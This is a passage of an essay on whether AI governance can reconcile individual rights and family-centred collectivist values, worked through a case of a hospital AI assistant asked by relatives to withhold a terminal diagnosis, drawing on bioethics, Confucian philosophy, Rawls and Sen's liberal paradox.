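# Can AI governance serve both individualist and collectivist values without trade-offs?

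## What it would mean to serve two sets of values at once

AI governance consists of the laws, company policies and design choices that determine how AI systems behave and who is responsible for them. Much of it has to work across borders, because people in very different societies use the same few systems. These people disagree about how much a person's own choices should count when a family, a community or a nation wants something else. Individualism is the view or habit of putting a person's own choices, rights and goals before those of the group, while collectivism is the view or habit of putting the group's goals, and duties to it, before the person's own choices. A policy that suits one may fail the other, and it is an open question how much of that conflict good design can remove.

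### The diagnosis case

Suppose a hospital gives its patients an AI assistant that explains test results. A scan shows that an elderly woman is terminally ill. Her children find out first and ask the assistant not to tell her. She then asks it what the scan found.

Fan (2000), in *Truth Telling to the Patient*, sets out two principles that lead to opposite answers. Under what he calls the Western principle of autonomy, a competent patient has final authority over her treatment, and the decision rests on her own preferences and idea of a good life. The doctor must therefore tell her the diagnosis, the prognosis and the options directly, however harsh they are, unless there is substantial evidence that the truth would do her severe harm or she clearly says she does not want to know. The reasoning comes from the bioethicist Edmund Pellegrino, Fan's opponent in the paper, who argued that nobody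 can choose freely while others withhold or falsify the facts.

The East Asian principle, as Fan states it, gives final authority to the family as a whole, which must use it for the patient's best interests, judged by the local culture's shared idea of a good life. Her illness is the whole family's trouble, so a relative should deal with the doctors and spare her the burden. Telling her directly would isolate her from the people whose job is to carry that burden with her. On this view, the children's request is a form of care, and an assistant that answered her question would be meddling.

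Fan's claim that most East Asians oppose telling a patient that she is dying dates from the 1990s and should not be taken as a finding about today. He also does not settle whether a family may refuse treatment for a competent patient without consulting her, which leaves a large gap in the principle.

In *Delivering serious news in palliative care and its relationship with moral distress*, a qualitative study, the moral conflict that physicians reported most often was a family's request to withhold information. Researchers have begun to test AI models on similar dilemmas. In one prompt from *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), a patient doubts a prescribed treatment, but the family insists that questioning a doctor is inappropriate. In another, someone must choose between a hard-won professional opportunity and a religious event that the whole community attends.

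### Measured tendencies and moral doctrines

Psychologists have measured individualism and collectivism for decades, but they measure something narrower than what moral philosophers debate. Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* defines individualism as the extent to which people feel independent rather than interdependent as members of larger wholes. It is one of six dimensions on which he scores countries from roughly 0 to 100. Individualism in this sense means that society expects people to make their own choices, which is different from egoism. Collectivism means that a person knows their place in life, as determined by society, and doesn't imply closeness. Hofstede compares his world maps to rough climate maps because people within a country vary quite a bit.

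Triandis and Gelfand (1998), in *Converging Measurement of Horizontal and Vertical Individualism and Collectivism*, measured individual people instead. They started from four attributes that Triandis had proposed earlier:

- whether people define themselves in personal or collective terms;
- whether their own goals or the group's goals come first;
- whether they treat relationships as exchanges or as communal ties;
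- whether their own attitudes or the group's norms do more to determine what they do.

They also distinguished horizontal patterns, which stress equality, from vertical patterns, which stress hierarchy. When 326 South Korean students responded to 27 statements, their answers fell into the same four clusters that earlier work had found in the United States: horizontal and vertical individualism, and horizontal and vertical collectivism. Horizontal collectivists share goals with others but do not submit easily to authority. Vertical collectivists sacrifice their own goals for the group's and obey its leaders even when they find an order extremely distasteful. The two kinds of collectivism were harder to tell apart in practice. Among 127 Illinois students, scores on the attitude statements for each correlated at 0.50. But the difference matters when families make decisions about a patient's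 care. A family meeting in which the mother speaks would probably suit a horizontal collectivist, while a decision by the eldest son would probably suit a vertical one.

Triandis and Gelfand also treat individualism and collectivism as independent dimensions, so one person can score high on both. A single policy may still fail to satisfy both, because a patient who values her own choices and her family's peace may feel the conflict between them herself.

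A third line of work concerns how people see themselves. In *Culture and the Self*, Markus and Kitayama (1991) distinguish people with an independent self, who act mainly on their own thoughts and feelings, from people with an interdependent self, who act largely on what they believe the others in a relationship think and feel. People with an interdependent self still have their own opinions and abilities, but they see controlling these for the sake of the relationship as part of growing up. Markus and Kitayama presented the contrast as a general tendency, and they suspected that the typical American view of the self fits White, middle-class men best.

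The evidence for their theory is weaker than its fame suggests. In *Culture and self* (1999), Matsumoto reviewed the studies they cited and other literature, and concluded that the evidence severely challenges the theory as an explanation of national differences. According to *Beyond the 'east–west' dichotomy* (2016), research in this area has relied too much on comparing North Americans with East Asians, and the usual questionnaires frequently fail to show the cultural differences the theory predicts. The 2016 project involved 71 researchers and 55 cultural groups in 33 countries, according to *Beyond East and West Differences*, a teaching text from Maricopa Community Colleges.

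A survey average of these tendencies may help a hospital predict what its patients will want, but even a perfect measure would not settle whose wishes ought to prevail. On a liberal theory of rights, the doctors owe the woman an honest answer even if most of her neighbours would rather keep her in the dark. Confucian harmony, or *he*, is an ideal of different parties adjusting to one another for the good of each and all. It does not mean obedience or knowing one's place, so a Confucian can criticise a family that silences its mother.

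### No single Western or Eastern view

The two principles reflect a real philosophical difference. *Medicine and Society* (2008) explains that several Western philosophers define a person by rationality, self-consciousness and autonomous moral agency, which leads naturally to the patient's self-determination, while Confucianism views persons and their autonomy differently. But this difference between traditions of thought is a poor guide to how populations differ.

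Fan himself notes that some European nations share the family-centred practice to a degree, and *Delivering serious news* cites similar observations from palliative care in Brazil. Conversely, the scoring rubric of *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical AI, lists violations of patient autonomy first, with informed consent and the right to refuse treatment as examples. An assistant that helped hide a diagnosis would presumably lose marks.

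Families inside a supposedly collectivist society also disagree among themselves. *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients*, an interview study with patients' relatives in China, found that the family usually decides whether the patient learns of the cancer. Keeping the secret became harder as the disease advanced, because the relatives had to invent reasons for each new treatment, and at the terminal stage they often argued over whether to stop treating. In 2025, Jing-Ru Li of the University of Otago published interviews on family-oriented consent in China. Li reports that its harms include delayed treatment and psychological abandonment, and that patients and family members hold opposing views of the practice. In *The sky on our shoulders*, a study of people caring for relatives with advanced lung cancer, most had chosen to tell the patient, and one of them said that their mother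 blamed the children for it.

*Justification for requiring disclosure of diagnoses and prognoses to dying patients*, by a clinician who worked in a Saudi hospital, makes the most pointed criticism of withholding a diagnosis. It opens with a woman dying of colorectal cancer whose sons and daughters had convinced her that she had a treatable infection. She died without settling her affairs or saying goodbye. The paper argues from Islamic ethics, so the case for disclosure does not need liberal premises.

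Collectivist ethics also have more than one source. Markus and Kitayama count African cultures among the interdependent ones. Ubuntu, a southern African ethic often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons", grounds duties to the community without drawing on Confucian ideas of family roles. A designer who had satisfied a Confucian critic would still have to consult an ubuntu thinker.

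### Five outcomes that look alike

Value synthesis is the attempt to find one policy that people with different sets of values all endorse, rather than choosing among those values. Quite different results can be mistaken for it.

Common ground is whatever both views already accept. The children and any defender of their mother's rights want her free of pain, and neither would let the assistant send the scan to a stranger. Neither side gives up anything by agreeing on these points, but the agreement does not resolve their dispute, because only one view favours answering the question the woman has asked.

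A Pareto improvement is a change that is better by at least one set of values and worse by none. For example, a hospital that already informs every patient about their condition might also offer each of them the chance to have relatives in the room. That could be better by family-centred values without taking anything from the patient. The policies that allow no such improvement make up the Pareto frontier. Moving along the frontier involves a trade-off, because any gain by one set of values means a loss by the other.

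In a compromise, each side gives up something it values to avoid a worse outcome. The assistant might tell the woman that her illness is serious but not how long she has to live. She would then miss part of the truth, and the children, who wanted the illness kept from her, would not get their wish. Both sides may accept this arrangement and still think it wrong, so acceptance alone is poor evidence of synthesis.

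Accommodation means applying different rules to different people, communities or countries. For example, one hospital could set its AI assistant to answer patients, while another could set it to refer them to their families. This can resolve a disagreement between the two hospitals, but it does little for a mother and her children who disagree within one of them.

Finally, one side can override the other. The developer fixes a single answer for everyone, and the people who object must accept it. Overriding can be justified, since rights exist to protect some claims against the group's wishes. But it becomes misleading when the winning side describes its own values as everybody's.

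### Scoring the options

Some numbers make the differences easier to see. The harmony view in this table stands for the family-centred position that Fan describes.

*Invented scores out of 10, for illustration only*

| Policy | Rights view | Harmony view |
|---|---|---|
| Always tell the patient | 8 | 3 |
| Let the family decide | 2 | 8 |
| Toss a coin between those two policies | 5 on average | 5.5 on average |
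| Ask each patient in advance who should hear the news, then hold a family meeting | 8 | 6 |

Asking in advance is a Pareto improvement over always telling, because both score 8 on the rights view and asking in advance scores three points higher on the harmony view. It also beats the coin toss on both views, 8 to 5 on rights and 6 to 5.5 on harmony. Its advantage over the coin toss is more fragile because it depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. If asking in advance had scored 5 on the harmony view, the coin toss would have scored half a point higher on that view.

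Letting the family decide scores two points higher on harmony than asking in advance, but six points lower on rights, so both policies lie on the frontier and a trade-off remains. The larger difference in rights doesn't settle the choice. Nothing in the table makes a point of rights worth the same as a point of harmony, so whoever sets their relative value in effect chooses the policy.

Existing medical guidance comes close to the policy of asking. The 2005 text of the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Lisbon on the Rights of the Patient* (1981, reaffirmed 2015) recognises a patient's right not to know, on explicit request and unless another person's life depends on it, and a right to choose who should be told instead. When relatives demand silence, *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma* (an aggressive brain cancer) advises showing respect for the family's values, explaining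 that the medical team will not lie, and asking the patient whether she wants the information herself or prefers that her family receive it.

This synthesis is on largely liberal terms. It requires no concession from the rights view, which already made an exception for patients who do not want to know. Families get a meeting, a respectful hearing and, in many cases, the silence they wanted. They do not get the final authority, which Fan says belongs to them, so the family-centred view scores only 6.

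Opponents of asking in advance might still accept it, depending on why they value the family's authority. If they value it because it protects the patient and keeps the family at peace, then the Chinese findings on secrets that come out and patients who feel abandoned are reasons to lower the score of 8. If that score dropped to 5, asking in advance would be the better option under both views, and the trade-off would disappear. Evidence of this kind won't change their minds if they believe the authority belongs to the family whatever the results.

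There are three separate questions: whether some policy would be better for both sides than the present one, whether any conflict would remain once someone has found that policy, and who decides how to settle what remains. In the table, a hospital that always tells could switch to a policy that is better for both sides, but some conflict would remain, and no score could determine who decides how to settle it.

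### Where optimisation runs out

AI developers often answer the third question without noticing, through preference training. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their judgements as a score called the reward, and the developers adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. If six in ten raters prefer that the assistant answer the dying woman candidly, a single reward will generally rank the candid reply higher, and the other four raters' preferences won't change that ranking.

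*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method does not technically favor any value system and leaves open which preferences are morally acceptable. More broadly, the paper, whose contributors come from universities and AI companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes that AI should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, so it also has to ask whose idea of flourishing AI should support.

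They begin with values that recur across many cultures, among them bodily and psychological safety, the ability to form relationships and the ability to exercise agency. They concede that even these are not universal, that societies interpret them differently, and that some traditions rank them below collective stability. They conclude that where values are fundamentally opposed, designing AI is "an inescapable exercise in normative choice rather than simple optimization". The table shows this on a small scale. Optimisation can move a hospital from always telling patients to asking them in advance, but whether to ask in advance or leave the matter to the family is a normative choice.

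Laukkonen and colleagues favour values that embrace liberty and pluralism, or at least do not preclude them, and would let communities adapt AI models under many separate centres of oversight. A committed collectivist could fairly reply that this ranks liberty above stability from the outset. Laukkonen and colleagues accept much of this objection. They write that every call for alignment has a cultural vantage point, and that many people will find the result somewhere between non-optimal and harmful.

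The harder problem is that they want "individual users and communities" to keep the power to decide what an AI system pursues. In the diagnosis case, the user is the mother, and the community nearest to her is the family that wants to keep the diagnosis from her. The assistant will answer her if it takes its settings from the user, but will stay silent if it takes them from the community.

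## Philosophical arguments on whether rights and harmony conflict

Having an assistant take its settings from either the mother or her family seems to require a choice between her rights and the family's harmony. Some philosophers think the two values inherently conflict, while others think the conflict comes from a crude idea of rights, harmony, or both.

### The case that they conflict

Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford historian of ideas, gave the classic argument that some conflicts between values cannot be fully resolved. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he attacked the belief that all good things must ultimately be compatible. People want liberty, equality, justice and security for their own sake, and more of one can mean less of another. This view, called value pluralism, holds that there are several basic values, which can conflict and do not reduce to a single one.

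Berlin also held that basic values are often incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures them. Joseph Raz proposed a test for this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). If two options are exactly equal in value, a small improvement to one makes it the better option. So if neither option seems better even after such an improvement, they were not equal. Someone torn between telling every patient bad news and letting every family decide would probably still be torn if the hospital trained its doctors to break the news slightly more gently. Sceptics reply that this person may not know which option is better. But if Raz is right, no research will establish exactly how much harmony makes up for a given loss of rights.

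Pluralism establishes only that goods can conflict, so an argument specifically about rights and harmony is needed to show that those two do.

*Human Rights and Confucian Values* (Buljan, 2025) sets out such an argument, beginning with two ideas of the self. Human rights presuppose an autonomous, rational individual who has claims whatever her role in society. Classical Confucians thought that a person exists in and through relationships. Being a daughter, a teacher or a neighbour is part of who she is, and her duties come from those roles. Rights protect people from an antagonism that Hobbes and Kant considered natural, whereas Confucians consider harmony natural and expect people to fit their wishes to those of others. Because proper conduct depends on role and rank, Buljan finds no basis in Confucian ethics for treating everyone equally.

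Buljan illustrates the difference with a quarrel between a professor of Kantian philosophy and his assistant. The assistant published a harsh review of the professor's book, believing he had a right to point out its mistakes, and the two stopped speaking. She suggests that a Confucian assistant would have raised the mistakes respectfully and in private, and would have dropped the matter if the professor refused to admit them.

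The argument moves too quickly from what people are to what rights they can claim. A liberal can agree that being a mother is central to who the dying woman is and still hold that nobody may deceive her about her own body. In *Cross-Purposes* (1989), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor separated the question of whether individuals or relationships come first in explaining social life from the question of whether a society should put individual rights or collective goods first. Buljan also presents Michael Sandel as a defender of the liberal view that only chosen roles bind us, but Sandel described that view in order to attack it.

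Buljan does not think the conflict is total, and she calls the choice between Chinese and Western values a false dichotomy. Confucians have a version of the golden rule (*shu*). Mencius, the most influential Confucian after Confucius, said that a ruler who lets people fall into poverty and then punishes their crimes has trapped them. The overlap is limited, because rulers were expected to serve the people but the people had no part in governing, and only a few aristocrats could depose a tyrant. She concludes that Confucian texts support human rights that rest on people's responsibility for one another, but not rights that rest solely on individual autonomy. The diagnosis case does not fit neatly into either category, because the mother is claiming something for herself against people who sincerely believe they are looking after her.

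### Harmony without sameness

The main Confucian texts on harmony allow more disagreement than the word suggests. In *Analects* 13.23, Confucius says that the exemplary person harmonises with others without being the same as them. The *Zuozhuan*, an ancient commentary on a court chronicle, illustrates the difference with a conversation. The duke of Qi boasts of his harmony with his minister Ju, who always agrees with him. The philosopher Yanzi replies that this is mere sameness, like flavouring water with more water. He compares harmony to soup, which a cook makes by balancing different ingredients. In the same way, a good minister improves a plan the duke likes by pointing out what is wrong with it.

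In *Active Harmony, Passive Harmony, Freedom, and Domination* (2020), Chenyang Li builds a theory from these passages. In active harmony, people with different views engage with one another and adjust, reaching an outcome that gives each of them balanced consideration. Tension is a normal part of this process, which never reaches a final state. In passive harmony, people coexist peacefully but leave one another alone, like the people of two countries the Daoist thinker Laozi imagined, who can hear each other's roosters and dogs but never visit. Unlike either form of harmony, domination involves one party controlling another by force or threat, which can be unspoken. The duke never had to warn Ju, because both understood who held the power. Li notes that people in China now say they "have been harmonised" when the government silences them.

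By this standard, a family that decides to stay silent without hearing from the mother has not achieved active harmony, even if the ward is calm. She is in some ways worse off than Ju, because he knew what the duke was deciding.

Li does not object to hierarchy as long as those lower down can speak and be heard. Rank might even help the mother, since her children owe her filial respect (*xiao*). Under *Analects* 4.18, children may argue gently with their parents but must stay reverent if the parents do not listen, so her children should give way once she insists on knowing. According to other early texts, however, a widow should follow her son, so the tradition can support either answer. Modern psychologists also distinguish two forms of filial piety. Buljan cites research by Yeh and Bedford that associates the reciprocal form, based on mutual affection, with greater openness and empathy,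 and the authoritarian form with less openness and more neuroticism. A hospital could encourage the reciprocal form without encouraging the authoritarian one.

Li's account still doesn't settle the diagnosis case. Harmony requires that each person get their due, and Li admits that deciding what that is is among the hardest problems for any social philosophy. A liberal will say that the mother is due the truth, while Fan, who defends the family's authority, will say that she is due protection from the truth.

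In *Soup, Harmony, and Disagreement*, David Wong (2020) makes a similarly cautious argument that harmony and the freedom to think differently can support each other even in pluralistic societies, but that conflict between them is always possible. He draws a comparison with Asoka, an Indian king of the third century BCE who used his edicts to ask religious groups to listen to one another and restrain their criticism of each other.

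Wong argued earlier, in *Rights and Community in Confucianism* (2004), that a community needs critics to discover its own good and so should give them a right to speak. A right based on the common good works well for a minister who spots a flaw in a policy, but it might not protect a patient who asks about her own scan, because her neighbours may gain nothing from the answer.

### Rights as something to fall back on

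Joseph Chan, a political philosopher from Hong Kong, offers another way to reconcile rights and harmony. In *Confucian Perfectionism* (2014), he argues that people in a good relationship act out of care and do not press claims against each other, but that rights are a fallback to protect the weaker party when a relationship fails. On this account, a Confucian can support legal rights while hoping that people seldom use them, much as a happy couple can support divorce law.

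Chan's proposal removes a good deal of the conflict, since most families who care for a dying parent never need to invoke a right. But somebody has to judge when a relationship has failed. The children would say that theirs is working well, and the mother cannot object to a secret she does not know about. Keeping rights as a fallback also affects relationships that have not failed. If the children know that the assistant will answer their mother whenever she asks, they may talk to her sooner, or they may keep the tablet away from her. Chan's critics can therefore argue that rights change family life even before anyone invokes them, though whether they damage or strengthen trust is an empirical question.

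Tongdong Bai, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, gives rights a larger role. In *Against Political Equality* (2020), he argues that people can accept rights without accepting the liberal theory of the autonomous person, and he bases rights on Confucian duties of care. If a government owes its people food and humane treatment, one can say that they have a right to both. These rights may differ from liberal ones. Bai rejects "one person, one vote" as the sole basis for choosing a government and would reserve part of the legislature for people selected on merit. So two societies could both endorse rights and still disagree about what people have a right to.

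The economist Amartya Sen disputed the supposed conflict between rights and harmony by questioning the idea of distinct Asian values. In the 1990s, leaders such as Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore argued that Asian societies put order and community before individual liberty, and Asian governments took up this theme in the Bangkok Declaration of 1993. Sen replied in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997) that Asia, home to most of the world's people, has no set of values that all its people share and others lack. Confucius said that someone serving a prince should tell him the truth even if it offends him. Asoka championed tolerance in India, while Plato and Augustine defended order and discipline in the West. Sen also noted that advocates of Asian values were usually in government.

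Later work strengthens his point about diversity. Cheang and Ho (2026), in *Beyond Confucian Perfectionism and Democracy*, note that religious people in Japan identify more readily with Shinto and Buddhism than with Confucianism. They add that Han Feizi, an ancient Chinese critic of the Confucians, counted eight rival Confucian schools. In China, one-person households rose from 5 per cent in the 1990s to 15 per cent in 2010, which surprised scholars who had expected the extended family to prevent this.

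Sen's reply refutes the claim that a whole continent has chosen harmony over liberty, but it does not show that the two never conflict. Sen would hardly have claimed that, since he had proved in 1970 that even minimal personal rights can clash with a preference everyone shares. The conflict can arise within a family in Singapore or in Sweden, for example in an argument about a mother's scan.

### Agreement without shared reasons

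People may not need to settle which account of rights or harmony is true. The American philosopher John Rawls asked in *Political Liberalism* (1993) how citizens with different religions and philosophies could live under one constitution. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which each group accepts the same political principles for reasons from its own doctrine. A Catholic might support religious freedom because faith must be voluntary, and a secular Kantian because persons are autonomous. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, which either side would break if it became strong enough. Because each side thinks the principles are right, an overlapping consensus is closer to value synthesis than to compromise.

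Taylor applied a similar idea to human rights across civilisations in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1999). He separated norms of conduct from the philosophical reasons for them and from the legal devices that protect them, such as rights that individuals can enforce in court. He argued that people might agree on the norms without agreeing on the other two. His main example was reformist Buddhists in Thailand who supported democracy and human rights on the basis of non-violence, without the Western language of individual dignity. Taylor thought people could agree on norms before they understood each other's reasons, though he hoped that understanding would follow.

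This approach works well for broad principles. Fan and his liberal opponent Pellegrino could both sign a list requiring hospitals to be truthful, relieve suffering, respect families and protect the vulnerable. But the list does not rank these four norms, which can be ordered in 24 ways. The ranking matters only when a doctor cannot satisfy every norm at once, and in those cases two people who signed the same list may give opposite instructions.

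Rawls required a liberal conception of justice to give basic rights special priority over the general good, so a Confucian who accepted those rights but put family harmony first would not have been part of his overlapping consensus. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he asked less of the non-liberal societies he called "decent". They had to honour a shorter list of human rights and consult people as members of groups, though not as equal citizens. More societies can accept the shorter list, partly because it omits some of the rights they disagree about.

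David Wong doubts that overlapping consensus can meet the practical challenges of pluralism. In *Cosmopolitanism's Uneasy Relationship with Pluralism* (2025), he proposes a "toolkit" of values in place of a universal moral ideal, drawing on the Confucian idea that the right act is the one appropriate to the circumstances. A good doctor might similarly delay bad news for a patient who is delirious today and hurry it for one who needs to make a will. The weakness of this approach is that people such as the mother and her children may weigh the same values differently in the same circumstances, and somebody's judgement has to prevail.

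### Who has the last word

Fan's earlier paper, *Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination* (1997), explains why rewording cannot resolve the dispute. Fan rejected the common assumption among bioethicists that every culture shares an abstract principle of autonomy and merely applies it differently. He argued that self-determination and family-determination are incommensurable principles. Self-determination lets each person define their own good and values independence, while family-determination assumes that the good is objective and values harmonious dependence.

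Asking each patient in advance whether she wants to hear the news or leave everything to her son already means rejecting Fan's principle, because the family then acts only with her permission, which she can presumably withdraw later. The policy seems neutral between the two principles if one looks only at outcomes, since she can choose either arrangement.

Defenders of asking can reasonably reply that if patients really do see themselves as part of a family that decides together, most will defer to it, and asking will produce nearly all the results that the family-centred view favours. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 60 patients in 100 defer to their families and 40 ask to hear the news themselves, and that 25 of those 40 have families who would have told them anyway. The two principles then lead to different results for only 15 patients and the same result for 85, which is a considerable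 achievement for a policy meant to satisfy both sides.

But Fan's principle and the liberal right both exist for the other 15, because neither side needs a principle of authority when everyone wants the same thing. An advocate of family authority might add that the form itself does harm by inviting a frightened woman to think of her interests as separate from her children's. But if a patient has never been asked, her silence is poor evidence that she was content to defer, so it gives the family-centred view little support.

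If a hospital asks patients for their preference only after a bad scan, asking gives away the news, so it would have to ask everyone on admission. Some patients will leave the question blank. The assistant must then either answer them or refer them to their families, and whoever programs that default chooses between Fan's and Pellegrino's positions for these patients.

### Consensus, contest or harmony in AI

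Philosophers writing about AI have begun to borrow from these debates. In *Value Alignment*, Pak-Hang Wong (2024) observes that discussion of which values to build into AI systems has largely assumed that the goal is consensus. He also describes an agonistic model, named after the Greek word for a contest, and a harmonious model based on Confucianism.

On the consensual model, developers look for values that everyone could accept and build them into AI. This works only if people's values converge enough. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever growing ever changing patchy and polychrome quilt*, Leibo and colleagues call this assumption the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that ideally rational people would agree on one ethics if they talked for long enough. They consider it optional and doubtful, and worry that AI systems that ignore lasting moral disagreement will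 provoke resistance. In *Navigating AI Value Conflicts*, Xie likewise calls a universal standard for alignment "arguably untenable" and proposes an approach based on harmony in diversity.

The agonistic model comes from the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who argues that every consensus excludes somebody, and that in a healthy democracy people can keep challenging what has been settled while treating each other as legitimate adversaries, not enemies. A hospital that followed her would publish the assistant's rule on diagnoses, admit that the rule favours one side, and let patients' groups and family associations campaign to change it. A hospital that followed the harmonious model would care less about who won and more about whether the mother and her children adjusted to one another. It might have the assistant encourage them to talk before anyone needed a ruling.

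The two alternatives may be closer than they look, because Yanzi's soup also needs ingredients that differ. David Wong brings harmony into dialogue with the Greek idea of contest in *The Moral Beauty of Harmony in Music, Soup, Society, and State* (2025). Both models are better suited to revising a rule than to applying one. When the mother types her question, the assistant has to respond within seconds under whatever rule is in force.

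In the workshop paper *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) would limit what such contests can change. They oppose training AI to match people's aggregated preferences, because majorities sometimes prefer falsehoods or tolerate bribery. Instead they propose a fixed floor, which requires the system to aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Above the floor they allow wide variation. They name individualism versus collectivism as a legitimate trade-off, since no external benchmark shows either side to be right and neither requires breaking the floor. They would consider career advice incompetent if it imposed individualist assumptions on a collectivist user.

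Collectivism in general may be a legitimate option above the floor, but the children's request in the diagnosis case is at least partly below it. Kazeev and Phan reject deception even when it benefits the person deceived, so the assistant could not tell the mother that she has a treatable infection. They do allow it to do what an honest clinician may do, such as choosing what to emphasize and giving the information in stages. It could offer to go through the results with her doctor and her children present. It could also refuse to answer, since refusal breaks none of the constraints. But a refusal would probably alarm her, and one designed to keep her ignorant comes close to the strategic incompleteness that their definition of honesty prohibits.

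Kazeev and Phan anticipate the objection that the floor is itself a Western product. They concede that any defence of it belongs to some tradition, but reply that each item on it can be checked against something other than people's preferences. Accuracy can be checked against reality, for example, and competence against results. This does distinguish them from a rule about gender roles, but being checkable does not make a value more important than others. Researchers could also check whether families are still on speaking terms a year after a death, and nobody concludes from this that family peace belongs on the floor. Putting honesty first therefore needs a moral argument, and there may be a good one. A patient who cannot trust her assistant's statements has little use for it, whether her values are individualist or collectivist.

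### Leaving instead of agreeing

If people cannot agree on one rule, they could live under several and choose among them, an approach described here as accommodation with a right of exit. Cheang and Ho defend it for East Asia, using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving an arrangement) and voice (trying to change it from within). They want people to be able to move among many small jurisdictions with different rules. One of their models is Zhang Xianglong's proposal for a special district in China where people could live a Confucian life.

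Their main reason is that nobody can say with authority what Confucian culture requires today. People interpret its principles differently, families are changing in ways that no planner foresaw, and much of the tradition consists of habits that people cannot put into words. A government that enforces "Confucian values" is therefore enforcing some official's guess. If communities try different rules, people can compare the results. Exit is also easier than politics, since a family can live by its own customs without winning an election or defending those customs in a debate. Committed Confucians might accept the plan for practical reasons, because they could soon be a minority.

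Applied to AI, the plan would let each hospital set its own assistant's rule. In Li's terms this is passive harmony, which he ranks below active harmony but well above conflict. The hospitals would avoid a fight over a single national rule. Changing assistants is also much easier than changing countries. A patient who distrusts the hospital's assistant could show her scan to another one on her phone, if she can get a copy.

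The problem is how dissenters fare inside each community. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the people with most reason to leave a group are often the least able to. Girls brought up in a strict community may have little education or money, and leaving could cost them their whole family, so a formal right to exit is worth little to them. Hirschman noticed a related problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When the members who care most about quality leave first, those who stay lose their best critics. A Confucian district whose reformers had all moved away might become more like the duke's court, where people agreed but had little harmony.

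Cheang and Ho answer part of this by basing exit on the limits of knowledge rather than on a moral right to autonomy, so a Confucian can accept it without adopting liberal premises. But whatever the justification, the individual has the power to leave, so a community that thinks a daughter should not go without her family's consent must still let her go. The exit plan therefore gives the individual the final decision, as asking in advance does, although individuals would use that power less often.

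Freedom to leave a community is little help to people who lack information, as the dying woman's case shows. She is too ill to move house, and because her children have not told her she is dying, she thinks she is recovering and has no reason to look for another hospital or assistant. To give her a real choice, every community would have to tell its patients, before any diagnosis, that its assistant may withhold results at a family's request. Some family-centred communities could accept such a notice, but receiving it would still be an individual right that no community could vote away.

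## Proofs about combining conflicting preferences

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) proves that rights can conflict with unanimous preferences, even when those rights are smaller than the right to be told how an assistant handles bad news.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Sen began with choices that almost anyone would call private. If you prefer pink walls to white, society should let you have them, even if most of your neighbours would like to see them white. The same goes for whether you sleep on your back or your belly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, his argument concerns a planner who ranks whole states of society from better to worse, not a vote. The ranking has to meet three requirements:

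- it must work for any combination of individual preferences (unrestricted domain);
- if everyone prefers one outcome to another, it must put that outcome higher (the Pareto principle);
- at least two people must each have a private matter on which their own preference settles how two outcomes rank (minimal liberalism).

Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude thinks the book is indecent, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would get more enjoyment from the thought of Prude having to read it.

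| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The planner compares the outcomes in pairs:

1. "Nobody reads it" and "Prude reads it" differ only in what Prude reads, so his preference decides, and "nobody" ranks higher.
2. "Lewd reads it" and "nobody reads it" differ only in what Lewd reads, so his preference decides, and "Lewd" ranks higher.
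3. Both of them prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so "Prude" ranks higher.

Prude reading is therefore better than Lewd reading, which is better than nobody reading, which is better than Prude reading. The ranking is circular, so whatever the planner picks, some other outcome ranks above it.

The proof also works when the two rights have no outcome in common. Let one person decide between A and B, and another between C and D. From best to worst, the first ranks the four outcomes D, A, B, C, and the second ranks them B, C, D, A. Their rights put A above B and C above D, and their shared preferences put B above C and D above A, so the combined ranking is again a circle.

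Sen showed that such clashes can happen, not that they are common. Prude and Lewd could hold 36 combinations of strict rankings over the three outcomes, and only 2 of those produce a circle. But preferences in real families aren't random. Family members care what happens to one another, and the paradox arises only when people have preferences of that kind.

The diagnosis case as described so far is not an example of the paradox. Only the mother claims a right, and she and her children disagree, so there is no unanimous preference for her right to conflict with. A small change would make it an example. Suppose the illness is hereditary and her son has been tested too. Each wants to see their own result but cares even more that the other be spared, out of love rather than the disapproval and mischief that motivate Prude and Lewd. If both use their right to look, both will know, although both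 would have preferred that neither did.

### Escapes from the paradox

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed letting people waive their rights. In *A Pareto Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974), a person gives up a right if using it would lead, through other people's rights and shared preferences, to an outcome they like no better than the one they were trying to avoid. Karni calls such rights alienable in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*. For example, if Prude refuses to read the book, Lewd will read it, which Prude likes even less. So Prude waives his right to refuse and reads it himself.

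The mother and son could likewise agree that neither will look. But each would still like to peek, so the agreement needs an enforcer. If the hospital's assistant enforces it, it will have to refuse the mother when she changes her mind, which is close to the power her children originally wanted. Economists have also proposed letting people trade rights with one another. Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003), in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, deny that this is a libertarian solution.

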